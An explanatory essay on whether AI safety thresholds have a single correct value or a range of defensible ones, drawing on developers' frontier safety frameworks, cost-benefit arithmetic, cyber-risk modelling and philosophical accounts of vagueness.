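# Whether AI safety thresholds have one correct value or a range of defensible ones

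## What a safety threshold fixes and what "correct" could mean

An AI safety threshold is a value that a developer or regulator sets in advance, past which extra duties or limits apply to an AI system. The developer may then have to add safeguards, notify a government, wait or stop. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024). In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI traces laws in the European Union, California and New York to the companies' safety frameworks.

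Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research. One way to cross it is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, with automated research as a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, two years of progress happen in one, for a gain of about 81-fold. By the same arithmetic, a threshold at one and a half times the normal rate would require a 27-fold annual gain, and one at three times the normal rate would require a 729-fold gain.

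Why is the threshold set at two, and not slightly lower or higher? In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) complain that AI companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. Their criticism leaves open whether better justification would lead to a single correct value, possibly one nobody knows yet, or to several equally defensible ones.

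### Types of threshold

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure and developers can forecast it before training starts, so Koessler and colleagues recommend it as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) contrasts companies, which mostly rely on capability thresholds, with regulators. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. Reaching the threshold usually triggers safeguards, or a pause until they exist.

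A risk threshold states a probability and a severity of harm. US aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest a limit on how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for such a limit to decide releases on its own, and would use it mainly to help set capability thresholds.

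In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) define red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a developer adds, but they warn that no definition is generally accepted. Under their definition, a developer with good safeguards can go past a capability threshold but never a red line.

Compute is used as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. Models that use more compute have so far tended to be more capable, but compute is an imperfect proxy. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, and that a large model may have only benign abilities. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk because the harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse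 it, how skilled they are, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared.

Companies do not always say how their capability thresholds relate to the harms they consider severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI only partial credit on this point. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not explicitly tie its thresholds to that definition.

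Even if everyone knew exactly how much risk was acceptable, the capability threshold that kept risk at that level would still move whenever defences improved or more attackers appeared. The correct value can therefore change from one year to the next without anyone changing their mind about acceptable risk.

### Four choices inside one threshold

Writing a safety threshold such as "double the rate of progress" requires four decisions: what quantity to measure, where to put the cut-off, what evidence shows that a model is below it, and what happens if a model exceeds it.

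The quantity is harder to define than it looks. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers could take to mean twice the progress in AI capabilities or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this ambiguity in its change log when it settled on capabilities. The two measures differ because doubling an input to research need not double the result. A quantity that involves a comparison also needs a baseline. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that developers compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline is the latest rival model, each release can look like a small step while total risk climbs. For hacking ability, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled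 Cyber Threats* (2026) criticizes companies for often leaving unclear whether they are testing the model alone or what a novice or an expert can do with it.

A calculation by Anterola and colleagues shows that the same measurements can put a model above one proposed cut-off and below another. They used Anthropic's scores on a composite of capability benchmarks to compare Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, with a model the company had released 134 days earlier. The score rose at a rate of about 43.6 points a year between those two models, compared with a baseline of about 16.4 points a year between two older Claude models. That is 2.66 times the baseline, which is above a cut-off of two but well below the cut-off of five that Anterola and colleagues propose as a common minimum. The baseline is rough because it comes from only two models. The calculation also doesn't show that Mythos crossed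 Anthropic's own threshold, which further requires that automation plausibly caused the acceleration.

The rate of progress has to be estimated from evidence. If the tests are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 2.4 times the normal rate, and the threshold lies within that range, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. A developer that must show its model is below the threshold has not done so, while one that must act only on proof that the model has crossed it can continue. This is already a practical difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

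The response to crossing a threshold has changed most. According to GovAI, Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The July 2026 version gives two responses for the same threshold. One is the company's own plan, which includes security research projects, logs of all critical development work and published reports on risk. The other is a recommendation for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by a leading state would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendation on its own.

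Two hypothetical developers, North and South, both promise to act when AI doubles the rate of progress. Most of their rules come from the texts above.

- North measures the capabilities of its models. It waits until it has observed the doubling over three model generations, and then publishes a report.
- South measures the productivity of its researchers. It acts as soon as a doubling is plausible, and stops training until new safeguards are ready.

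If a shortage of computing power slows progress, productivity will double before capabilities do. South could then halt its work long before North has written anything, although both could truthfully report a cut-off of two to a regulator.

A milder change occurred within a single policy, which kept the same multiplier but added a second baseline. In the April 2026 wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, Anthropic set the threshold at double the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. By July, progress also had to be double the fastest extended progress the company had seen without such help. This made the threshold harder to cross, or left it equally hard.

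Thresholds with different numbers can also imply similar amounts of extra progress. OpenAI's April 2025 threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anterola and colleagues read "several" as three and find that OpenAI's threshold can then imply the same extra progress as Anthropic's. Three months at five times the normal rate yield fifteen months of progress, twelve more than normal, and Anthropic's figure of a year at double the rate also yields twelve extra months. OpenAI's threshold requires more advanced capabilities because the extra progress happens in less time.

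Whether "two" is correct is therefore a definite question only once the quantity, the evidence and the consequences are specified. Two might be right for a threshold that triggers a report and far too low for one that triggers a halt.

### Four answers

With those settled, one could claim to know that two is the right value. That claim needs an argument that 1.9 and 2.1 are both worse. Anthropic does not write as though it has such an argument, since it expects its industry recommendations to "evolve significantly" as it learns more.

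Another possibility is that a threshold has one right value, such as 1.7, but no one has the evidence to show it. On this view, Anthropic's revisions are attempts to get closer to that value, and when two developers choose different values for otherwise identical thresholds, at least one has made a mistake. People who think the right value is known and people who think it is hidden both accept the uniqueness claim, that exactly one value of a given threshold is right. They disagree only about how much anyone knows.

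The range claim holds instead that several values are defensible and none of them is better supported than the rest. If there were no sound objection to any value between 1.5 and 3, for example, those values would make up the defensible range, and any value outside it would be a mistake. Measurement noise would trigger a threshold of 1.05, and the damage might well be done before a threshold of 50 was reached.

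The remaining answer is that no value is better than any other. This is easily confused with the range claim because both reject a single right value, but it is inconsistent with the verdict on 1.05 and 50, and someone who believes it cannot call any threshold too lax.

Existing thresholds do not settle which of these four answers is right. Many regulators of dangerous industries limit an individual's yearly risk of death to one in a million, but Koessler and colleagues suspect that regulators have largely copied one another, so their agreement may not be evidence of a correct value. For accidents that kill a thousand people, acceptable yearly probabilities run from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. This variation does not rule out a correct value, because some regulators may have got it wrong, and the activities they regulate bring different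 benefits. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in 2024 generally agreed that thresholds need a justification but reached no consensus on what it should be, which is also compatible with all four answers.

### Ignorance and indeterminacy

A hidden correct value and a defensible range are hard to tell apart, because in both cases informed people disagree on the number after looking at the evidence. The two cases differ in whether those people have missed a fact.

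If two climbers put the height of an unsurveyed mountain at 6,100 and 6,300 metres, at least one of them is wrong, and a survey would show which. Their disagreement comes from ignorance. The age of majority, at which the law begins to treat a person as an adult, seems different. Japan lowered it from 20 to 18 in 2022 without discovering that 18 was the correct age. Facts about how people mature rule out 6 and 45, but they plausibly don't settle the choice between 18 and 20. If so, the choice is indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about which of the two ages is right for a survey to find.

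Both examples need qualifying. Surveyors must choose whether to count the ice on top of a mountain and what to take as sea level, but after that its height is a matter of measurement. And someone might insist that one age of majority would do more good than any other, and that we just haven't worked out which. The age of majority is indeterminate only if that argument fails. People can argue the same about an AI threshold, usually by calculating it from costs and risks.

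A developer that believes a threshold has one correct but unknown value can say there is a 70 per cent chance that it is below two, fund research to find it, and meanwhile set the line at 1.5 as a margin for error. If no such value exists, the 70 per cent is not a probability of anything. The developer may still have good reason to choose 1.5, because tests can miss what a model is able to do, but the margin would then allow for uncertainty about the model rather than about the correct threshold.

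Most AI thresholds probably involve ignorance, whether or not they also involve indeterminacy. How likely a given model is to help someone build a weapon is a question of fact, even if current estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues separate such questions from the value judgements that also go into an acceptable level of risk, such as how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be when the estimates are bad. Any indeterminacy is most likely in those judgements.

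Much of the interest in this question comes from its bearing on who should set the threshold. If there is one correct value to discover, the people to ask are probably those most likely to find it, such as risk analysts, biologists and security specialists. If several values are defensible, expertise gives nobody a special claim to choose among them, and the better question is who is entitled to choose for the people who will bear the risk. Koessler and colleagues lean towards the second view when they call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. However, it may take experts to find the limits of the defensible range, and people exposed to a danger may claim a say even if the correct value is a matter of fact.

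## The argument for one right value

Companies and regulators set safety thresholds for a purpose, and some values serve that purpose better than others. The main argument for the uniqueness claim builds on this. It has three premises:

1. A threshold is a tool for limiting harm at an acceptable cost.
2. For given probabilities, harms and costs, one setting does this best.
3. The setting that does this best is the right one.

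If the premises are true, a threshold has one right value whether or not anyone has worked it out.

The first premise depends on a contested ethical view. Koessler and colleagues observe that risk thresholds are based mostly on the principle of utility, which judges a rule by the harms and benefits it produces. Regulators can also build in other principles. For example, US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where especially vulnerable people are at risk, as in schools and hospitals. But someone who believes it is always wrong to expose others to serious danger without their consent would reject the premise outright.

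### When safeguards pay for themselves

Arithmetic supports the second premise. Suppose a model without extra safeguards has a probability p of causing a particular disaster in a given year, and the disaster would do D dollars of damage. The expected loss is then p × D a year, which is the average yearly loss over many such models. Expected loss is a common definition of risk. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continually, defines risk as the expected size of the harm from a system's behaviour over a set period.

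Now suppose that safeguards remove a share r of the probability and cost K dollars a year, counting staff, computing power and whatever legitimate users lose when the model refuses harmless requests. The safeguards save p × r × D a year on average, so they pay for themselves when p × r × D is greater than K. Dividing both sides by r × D gives the cut-off:

p* = K / (r × D)

The safeguards are worth having only when p is above p*, the point where their savings equal their cost. There is only one such point because the savings rise steadily with p while the cost stays the same.

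In an example with invented numbers, safeguards cost $200 million a year, remove 80 per cent of the risk and guard against a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. This makes p* 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000 a year. In dollars, the threshold is $250 million in expected losses a year. The dollar threshold also works for harms that happen all the time, such as fraud, for which the probability of a single disaster makes little sense.

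The cut-off depends on the response to crossing the threshold, even for the same model and the same disaster. Suppose that withdrawing the model would remove all of the risk but forgo $20 billion a year in benefits. Withdrawal would then cost $19.8 billion a year more than adding safeguards, and would also remove the fifth of the risk that safeguards leave. It is worth the extra cost only when p is above 0.099, about 400 times the cut-off for safeguards.

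Many people would balk at that second result, in which a developer just below the cut-off keeps its model running with safeguards and accepts a yearly chance of almost 2 per cent of a trillion-dollar disaster. They could avoid it by disputing the numbers, or by denying that a harm ten times as large is only ten times as bad. Dutch nuclear regulators take the second approach, according to Koessler and colleagues, by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be a hundred times less likely. Such a rule changes the formula, but the new formula still gives one answer for given inputs.

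### What the formula needs

The formula gives one answer only once its inputs are fixed. The table shows the cut-off for different values of K and D. These values are again invented, and the safeguards are assumed to remove 80 per cent of the risk in every case.

| Yearly cost of safeguards | Disaster worth $0.1 trillion | Disaster worth $1 trillion | Disaster worth $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
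| $100 million | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
| $200 million | 1 in 400 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 80 | 1 in 800 | 1 in 8,000 |

The strictest cut-off in the table is 0.0000125 and the loosest is 0.0125, a thousandfold difference. None of the inputs is outlandish. A developer that expects safeguards to be cheap and any disaster to be huge would add safeguards to a model that another developer, correctly applying the same formula to different estimates, would leave alone.

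This exposes a gap in the argument, because the second premise applies only "for given probabilities, harms and costs", while the conclusion has no such condition. The argument needs a fourth premise, that each input has one correct value. The spread in the table could be due only to ignorance of those values, in which case the premise could still be true. It could also come partly from disagreement about how to value harm and cost, which more data might not settle.

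Estimates of real damage also vary widely. Anterola and colleagues, in their work on hacking, use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate includes spending on defence but not the theft of intellectual property. They treat the losses reported to the FBI in 2024, only $16.6 billion, as a lower bound. A tenfold range in D produces a tenfold range in p*, so damage figures this uncertain leave the cut-off uncertain by at least a factor of ten.

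Some researchers aim only to find the right order of magnitude. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) states this as its aim. It estimates a developer's expected yearly liability from how often a model fails a safety test, how common the relevant situations are in actual use, and how severe the harm is. That precision is enough to reject a threshold that is a hundred times too high, but not to choose between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 6,000.

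The probability is also meaningless without a period and a scope. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. They also describe the US rules for rocket launches, which used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. In 2016 regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined. The new limit is more than three times each old one but allows about the same total risk. Two AI thresholds could likewise differ by a factor of three only because one covers more dangers than the other.

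### The cost of a small mistake

If a developer sets its threshold slightly above the cut-off of 0.00025, a model with p = 0.0003 could pass without safeguards. The safeguards would have saved $240 million a year and cost $200 million, so the mistake loses $40 million a year net. If the threshold is so high that a model with p = 0.0025 passes, the net loss is $1.8 billion a year.

The best threshold has the lowest average loss over all the models it will apply to. Suppose a regulator expects the yearly probability for a future model to be equally likely to take any value between zero and 0.001. The next table shows how much higher the average loss per model would be at each threshold than at the best one.

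| Threshold | Average yearly loss per model |
|---|---|
| 0 (safeguards for every model) | $25 million |
| 0.000125 | $6 million |
| 0.0002 | $1 million |
| 0.00025 | none |
| 0.0003 | $1 million |
| 0.0005 | $25 million |
| 0.001 (safeguards for no model) | $225 million |

The loss grows with the square of the threshold's error, because a threshold further from the best value puts more models on the wrong side, and the wrong decision costs the most for those additional models. Both effects are small near the best value. Only one model in twenty falls between 0.00025 and 0.0003, and the average loss for those models is $20 million, or $1 million averaged over all models.

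Many settings are therefore nearly as good as the best. A regulator choosing between 0.0002 and 0.0003 could reasonably toss a coin, since a long study might cost more than it saved. This is a weaker claim than the range claim, under which no value in the range is better supported than the rest. Here 0.00025 is better than 0.0003, so choosing 0.0003 is a mistake, though a small one. Defenders of the uniqueness claim can accept all of this and use it to explain why sensible regulators don't argue over such small differences.

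Two thresholds are sometimes equally good. If no model ever has a probability between 0.0002 and 0.0003, every threshold in that gap sorts the models the same way and has the same consequences. Such gaps are likely because there are only a handful of leading developers. But a regulator usually has to choose a threshold before it knows where the models will fall. If it thinks some might fall in the gap, one threshold has a lower expected loss than the others.

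The table also gives a reason to err on the strict side. A threshold at half the best value loses about $6 million per model, while one at twice the best value loses $25 million. Unneeded safeguards waste at most their cost, which is $200 million a year per model in this example, but the loss from missing safeguards keeps rising with the danger. Estimates of damage or cost are often off by a factor such as two or ten, and here an error of a given factor is more expensive when it makes the threshold too lax than when it makes it too strict. The exact figures depend on the assumption that every probability up to 0.001 is equally likely. If nearly all models were harmless, too strict a threshold could be the more expensive mistake, because the regulator would repeatedly impose the wasted $200 million.

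Accepting any near-optimal threshold does little to resolve disputes about the inputs, however. In this example, thresholds from 0.0002 to 0.0003 are within $1 million of the best, while the cut-offs in the earlier table ran from 0.0000125 to 0.0125. If two regulators disagree about the size of the disaster by a factor of ten, their ranges of near-optimal thresholds won't overlap.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

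Developers cannot read p off a model. They can test whether it finds software flaws or explains laboratory procedures, so a risk threshold such as 1 in 4,000 has to become a capability threshold before it is of much use to them. Koessler and colleagues set out three steps for this:

1. Set a risk threshold.
2. Build a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to the harm.
3. Use the risk model to find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the threshold.

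For the third step they suggest drawing on evidence such as near misses and small-scale harm, and on methods such as extrapolating trends.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a risk model uses a publicly available AI model's score on a test of hacking ability to estimate the yearly probability that it causes the trillion-dollar disaster. The probability is 1 in 8,000 for a score of 60, 1 in 4,000 for a score of 70, and 1 in 1,000 for a score of 80. If the risk threshold is 1 in 4,000, the capability threshold is a score of 70.

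Koessler and colleagues think that when companies set capability thresholds, they tend to ask mostly whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and to neglect how likely that harm is. The threshold can then be too strict if the harm is possible but very unlikely.

If the risk threshold has one correct value, so does the capability threshold, provided that risk always rises with capability and the developer measures only one capability. With two capabilities, such as hacking and persuasion, a model may reach the same risk by being excellent at one or fairly good at both. The correct boundary is then a line through all the combinations that carry a risk of 1 in 4,000. A company that publishes a single minimum score for each capability simplifies this line, and there may be several reasonable ways to do that.

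The correct capability threshold also depends on how the developer releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm from AI by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. The factor is lower when the developer vets users. It can be higher when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. If vetting cut the factor to a quarter, the risk at a score of 80 would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 4,000, and the correct threshold would move from 70 to 80.

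Translating thresholds into expected harm also shows when two companies are measuring different things. Anterola and colleagues compare OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking with Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish without human help, while Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model's help adds expected harm "at severe scale". The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Google DeepMind's without either company being wrong about how much risk is acceptable.

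### Why risk estimates should inform and not decide

Koessler and colleagues argue that the three steps should not determine the capability threshold and that risk estimates should not decide releases, because the estimates are too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are too rare to estimate well from past data. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them.

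Another problem is that a company that must act when its risk estimate passes a limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty gives it room to do so. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors or having different people estimate separate steps of the same scenario. For a biological attack, one group would estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so no single group would control the final figure.

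They would also let expert judgement and principles of safe design influence the capability threshold. One such principle is redundancy, which means having a second safeguard in case the first fails. A company might even learn that its capability threshold allows more risk than its risk threshold and keep the capability threshold anyway, either because the capability brings large benefits or because the company has good reason to distrust the risk estimate.

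None of this refutes the argument for one right value. A correct figure can exist even if estimates of it are unreliable, and redundancy is a sensible precaution against dangers that the risk model leaves out. The benefits of a capability could be included in K. But the advice does show that the argument offers developers little help today. If they can't yet calculate where the threshold goes, they have to decide some other way, and the premises don't provide one.

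### Attempts to fill in the numbers

Several groups have tried to estimate the chain from capability to harm, mostly for hacking. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has several possible states, and the probability of each state depends on the variables that feed into it. When new evidence arrives about one variable, a program recalculates the probabilities for the others.

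The Berkeley researchers illustrate this with phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get passwords or money. Their network links variables such as how well an AI system writes and how good a company's email filter is to the probability that an employee opens a malicious email.

A simplified example shows how the parts combine. In an experiment they cite, an AI system researched its targets and wrote to them, and 54 per cent clicked on the link, compared with 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. If a filter lets through one message in ten of either kind, the chance that a message succeeds is 1.2 per cent for ordinary phishing and 5.4 per cent with AI. In the same study, an AI model used for defence detected about 97 per cent of phishing messages. A filter that good would cut the success rate of AI-written messages to about 1.5 per cent, close to the 1.2 per cent for ordinary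 phishing under the weaker filter, even though the attacker's model is just as capable.

The network in the paper is only an illustration, and the researchers do not derive a threshold from it. They found plenty of information about phishing but no standard method for turning the results of model tests into probabilities. Anyone using the network would also have to keep revising it, including its structure, as attackers and defenders changed their methods.

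In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimated losses from cyberattacks in dollars. They built Bayesian networks for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state-level groups. For each kind, they estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, both with and without AI. Multiplying the four factors gives an expected yearly loss.

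For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine security experts estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used language models prompted to answer as specialists. A computer then drew thousands of samples from the estimates to produce a range of possible losses.

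Estimated losses were higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and lower in the other two, top-level espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, which is at least plausible. But part of the drop seems to come from the way they adjusted the estimates. The estimates without AI had wide ranges with a small chance of enormous losses, and the simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Removing the enormous losses lowers the average even if AI makes no difference to a typical attack.

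In the ransomware scenario, where the human and simulated experts could be compared directly, their estimates of the chance of success differed by 6 per cent on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were as much as 70 per cent lower. Because the factors multiply, the two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One group could put a model's added losses at $100 million, below a risk threshold of $250 million a year, while the other put them above it, at over $1 billion.

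The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task. An attacker should be at least as dangerous with an AI system that can solve harder tasks, and the human experts' estimates fit this. If risk really rose and fell as tasks got harder, it could cross the same limit several times, and one risk threshold would correspond to several capability thresholds. The estimates were more probably faulty, and Murray and colleagues mention that the language models may have been influenced by how relevant a task seemed to the step they were judging. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage, and publish them so that experts can find out which factor they disagree about.

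Anterola and colleagues are similarly cautious. They describe the attack volumes, success probabilities and exposure factors in their hacking calculation as illustrative values they chose themselves. They decline to give any number for biological weapons because the evidence is too thin.

Better data alone may not close the gap. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach back to a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events and gave each a probability. That works when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, but no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system. After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is still no consensus on how best to model AI risk, although the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already tells developers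 to use "state of the art" methods.

A perfect network could estimate p, and perhaps r and the physical damage behind D, but it would have no variable for how much a society should be willing to pay to avoid that damage. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge this when they call defining intolerable risk a societal challenge, not a statistical one.

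## Unclear terms and uncertain evidence

The cost formula takes exact numbers, but companies write most of their capability thresholds in ordinary words such as "significantly" and "severe". One argument for the range claim is that these words are too vague to pick out a single value. Another is that the evidence on AI risk supports several estimates, and therefore several thresholds. People who accept the uniqueness claim can reply to both that a right value exists, whether or not we can identify it from the wording or the evidence.

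### How companies word their capability levels

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical capability as one that could open "unprecedented new pathways" to it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High only after the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

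OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways to reach the Critical threshold for hacking. A model can find unknown flaws and write working attacks on them, without human help, "in many hardened real-world critical systems". Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal. Neither "many" nor "hardened" is quantified. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague". The wording of both thresholds may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026.

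Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons. The summary *CB Threat Models* defines it as the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe. An earlier Anthropic threshold also used "significantly", but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' abilities and risks, uses "meaningfully". CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it by "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. Google DeepMind's threshold for hacking uses the phrase "at severe scale", which is no more exact than Anthropic's wording.

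These words clearly apply to some models and not to others. A model that can only repeat a school chemistry textbook does not significantly help anyone make a weapon, and a model that could guide a beginner through the whole process does. It is harder to decide whether the words apply to models in between.

### The sorites argument

Vague words lead to an old puzzle called the sorites, from the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap. Repeating that step enough times implies that a million grains are not a heap.

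The same reasoning applies to CB-1. We can measure a model's uplift as the number of percentage points it adds to a novice's chance of making a known weapon.

1. An uplift of 0.1 points is not significant.
2. If an uplift of some size is not significant, neither is an uplift 0.1 points larger.
3. Therefore an uplift of 60 points is not significant.

The conclusion is absurd, because a model with that uplift could raise a novice's chance of success from 5 to 65 per cent. But the first premise is obviously true, and the second is hard to deny. Denying it means accepting that an extra tenth of a percentage point, too little for any realistic trial to detect, can make insignificant help significant.

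Developers face a slower version of this problem with each new model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) discusses Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. In one test, teams of specialists worked with the model on difficult research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for results produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. If no single improvement is large enough to change the decision, a series of models could go from clearly below CB-2 to clearly above it without the company ever acting.

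### A sharp boundary that nobody can know

In *Vagueness* (1994), the philosopher Timothy Williamson rejects the second premise. His view, epistemicism, is that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On this view, there is some exact uplift, say 23.7 points, at which help becomes significant.

Williamson attributes our ignorance of the boundary to how words get their meanings. The boundary of "significant" depends on how people use the word, in ways too complicated to trace. If the boundary is 23.7, slightly different usage might have put it at 23.8 without anyone noticing. Someone who guessed 23.7 would therefore be right only by luck and wouldn't know where the boundary is.

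If Williamson is right, every model either has CB-1 capabilities or lacks them, and a company that classifies a borderline model is right or wrong even if nobody can ever show which. More research would not settle the question, because a trial could establish that a model's uplift is 22 points but not whether 22 points is significant.

Epistemicism supplies a hidden value, but not the one the uniqueness claim needs. Williamson's boundary is where an English word begins to apply, while the uniqueness claim is about where extra safeguards ought to begin. If people started using "significant" more loosely next year, the boundary might fall from 23.7 to 19 points without weapons becoming any more dangerous or safeguards any cheaper. The word's boundary would match the best place for the threshold only by coincidence.

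### Several admissible boundaries

Kit Fine's "Vagueness, Truth and Logic" (1975) offers a different solution, known as supervaluationism. On this view, our use of a vague word leaves its boundary undecided. The word can be made precise in many ways that respect all its clear cases, and Fine counts each of these sharpenings as admissible. A statement is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if false on every one, and otherwise neither.

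Suppose the admissible ways of making "significant" precise put the boundary anywhere from 10 to 30 points. Then the statement "the uplift is significant" is false for an uplift of 5 points and true for one of 40. For an uplift of 20 points it is neither true nor false, because 20 is above some of the admissible boundaries and below others.

This also deals with the sorites. Each sharpening has a point at which an extra 0.1 makes the difference, so the second premise is false on every sharpening. But that point varies between sharpenings, which would explain why nobody can name the faulty step. Critics find it strange that "there is an exact boundary" comes out true when no number is the boundary. Another difficulty is that "admissible" seems vague too. If a boundary of 10 is admissible, it is hard to see why 9.9 would not be, so a range of admissible values may have no exact edges either.

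On Fine's view, the policy's wording does not settle whether a model with an uplift of 20 points has crossed CB-1. The developer could act once at least one admissible sharpening puts the model over the threshold, at 10 points, or wait until all of them do, at 30, and the meaning of "significant" does not determine which rule to follow.

Supervaluationism therefore supports a range claim, but only about what the word permits. Other reasons may still favour one value. A recipe that calls for a little salt permits many amounts, but one of them may taste best. Similarly, safeguards might do the most good with a threshold of 14 points, even though the word "significant" allows anything from 10 to 30.

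### Replacing the word with a number

A regulator can avoid much of this by replacing "significantly help" with "raise a novice's chance of success by at least 20 percentage points". It would still have to define "novice" and say how much time the novice gets, but it could also make those terms more exact.

In practice, replacing a vague word with a number removes only that word's vagueness. Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes the number two, but it also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. "Plausibly", "substantial" and "likely" all have borderline cases.

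An exact measure may also miss part of what the vague term it replaces covered. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes basing shared thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and OpenAI calls it the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that it cannot capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI also expects that applying any shared standard will take some judgement.

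Even with a perfect measure, the regulator would still have to explain why it chose 20 points. Calling 20 significant explains little, because 15 and 25 might be significant too. The regulator needs a reason based on harm and cost, and once it has one, the meaning of "significant" no longer matters.

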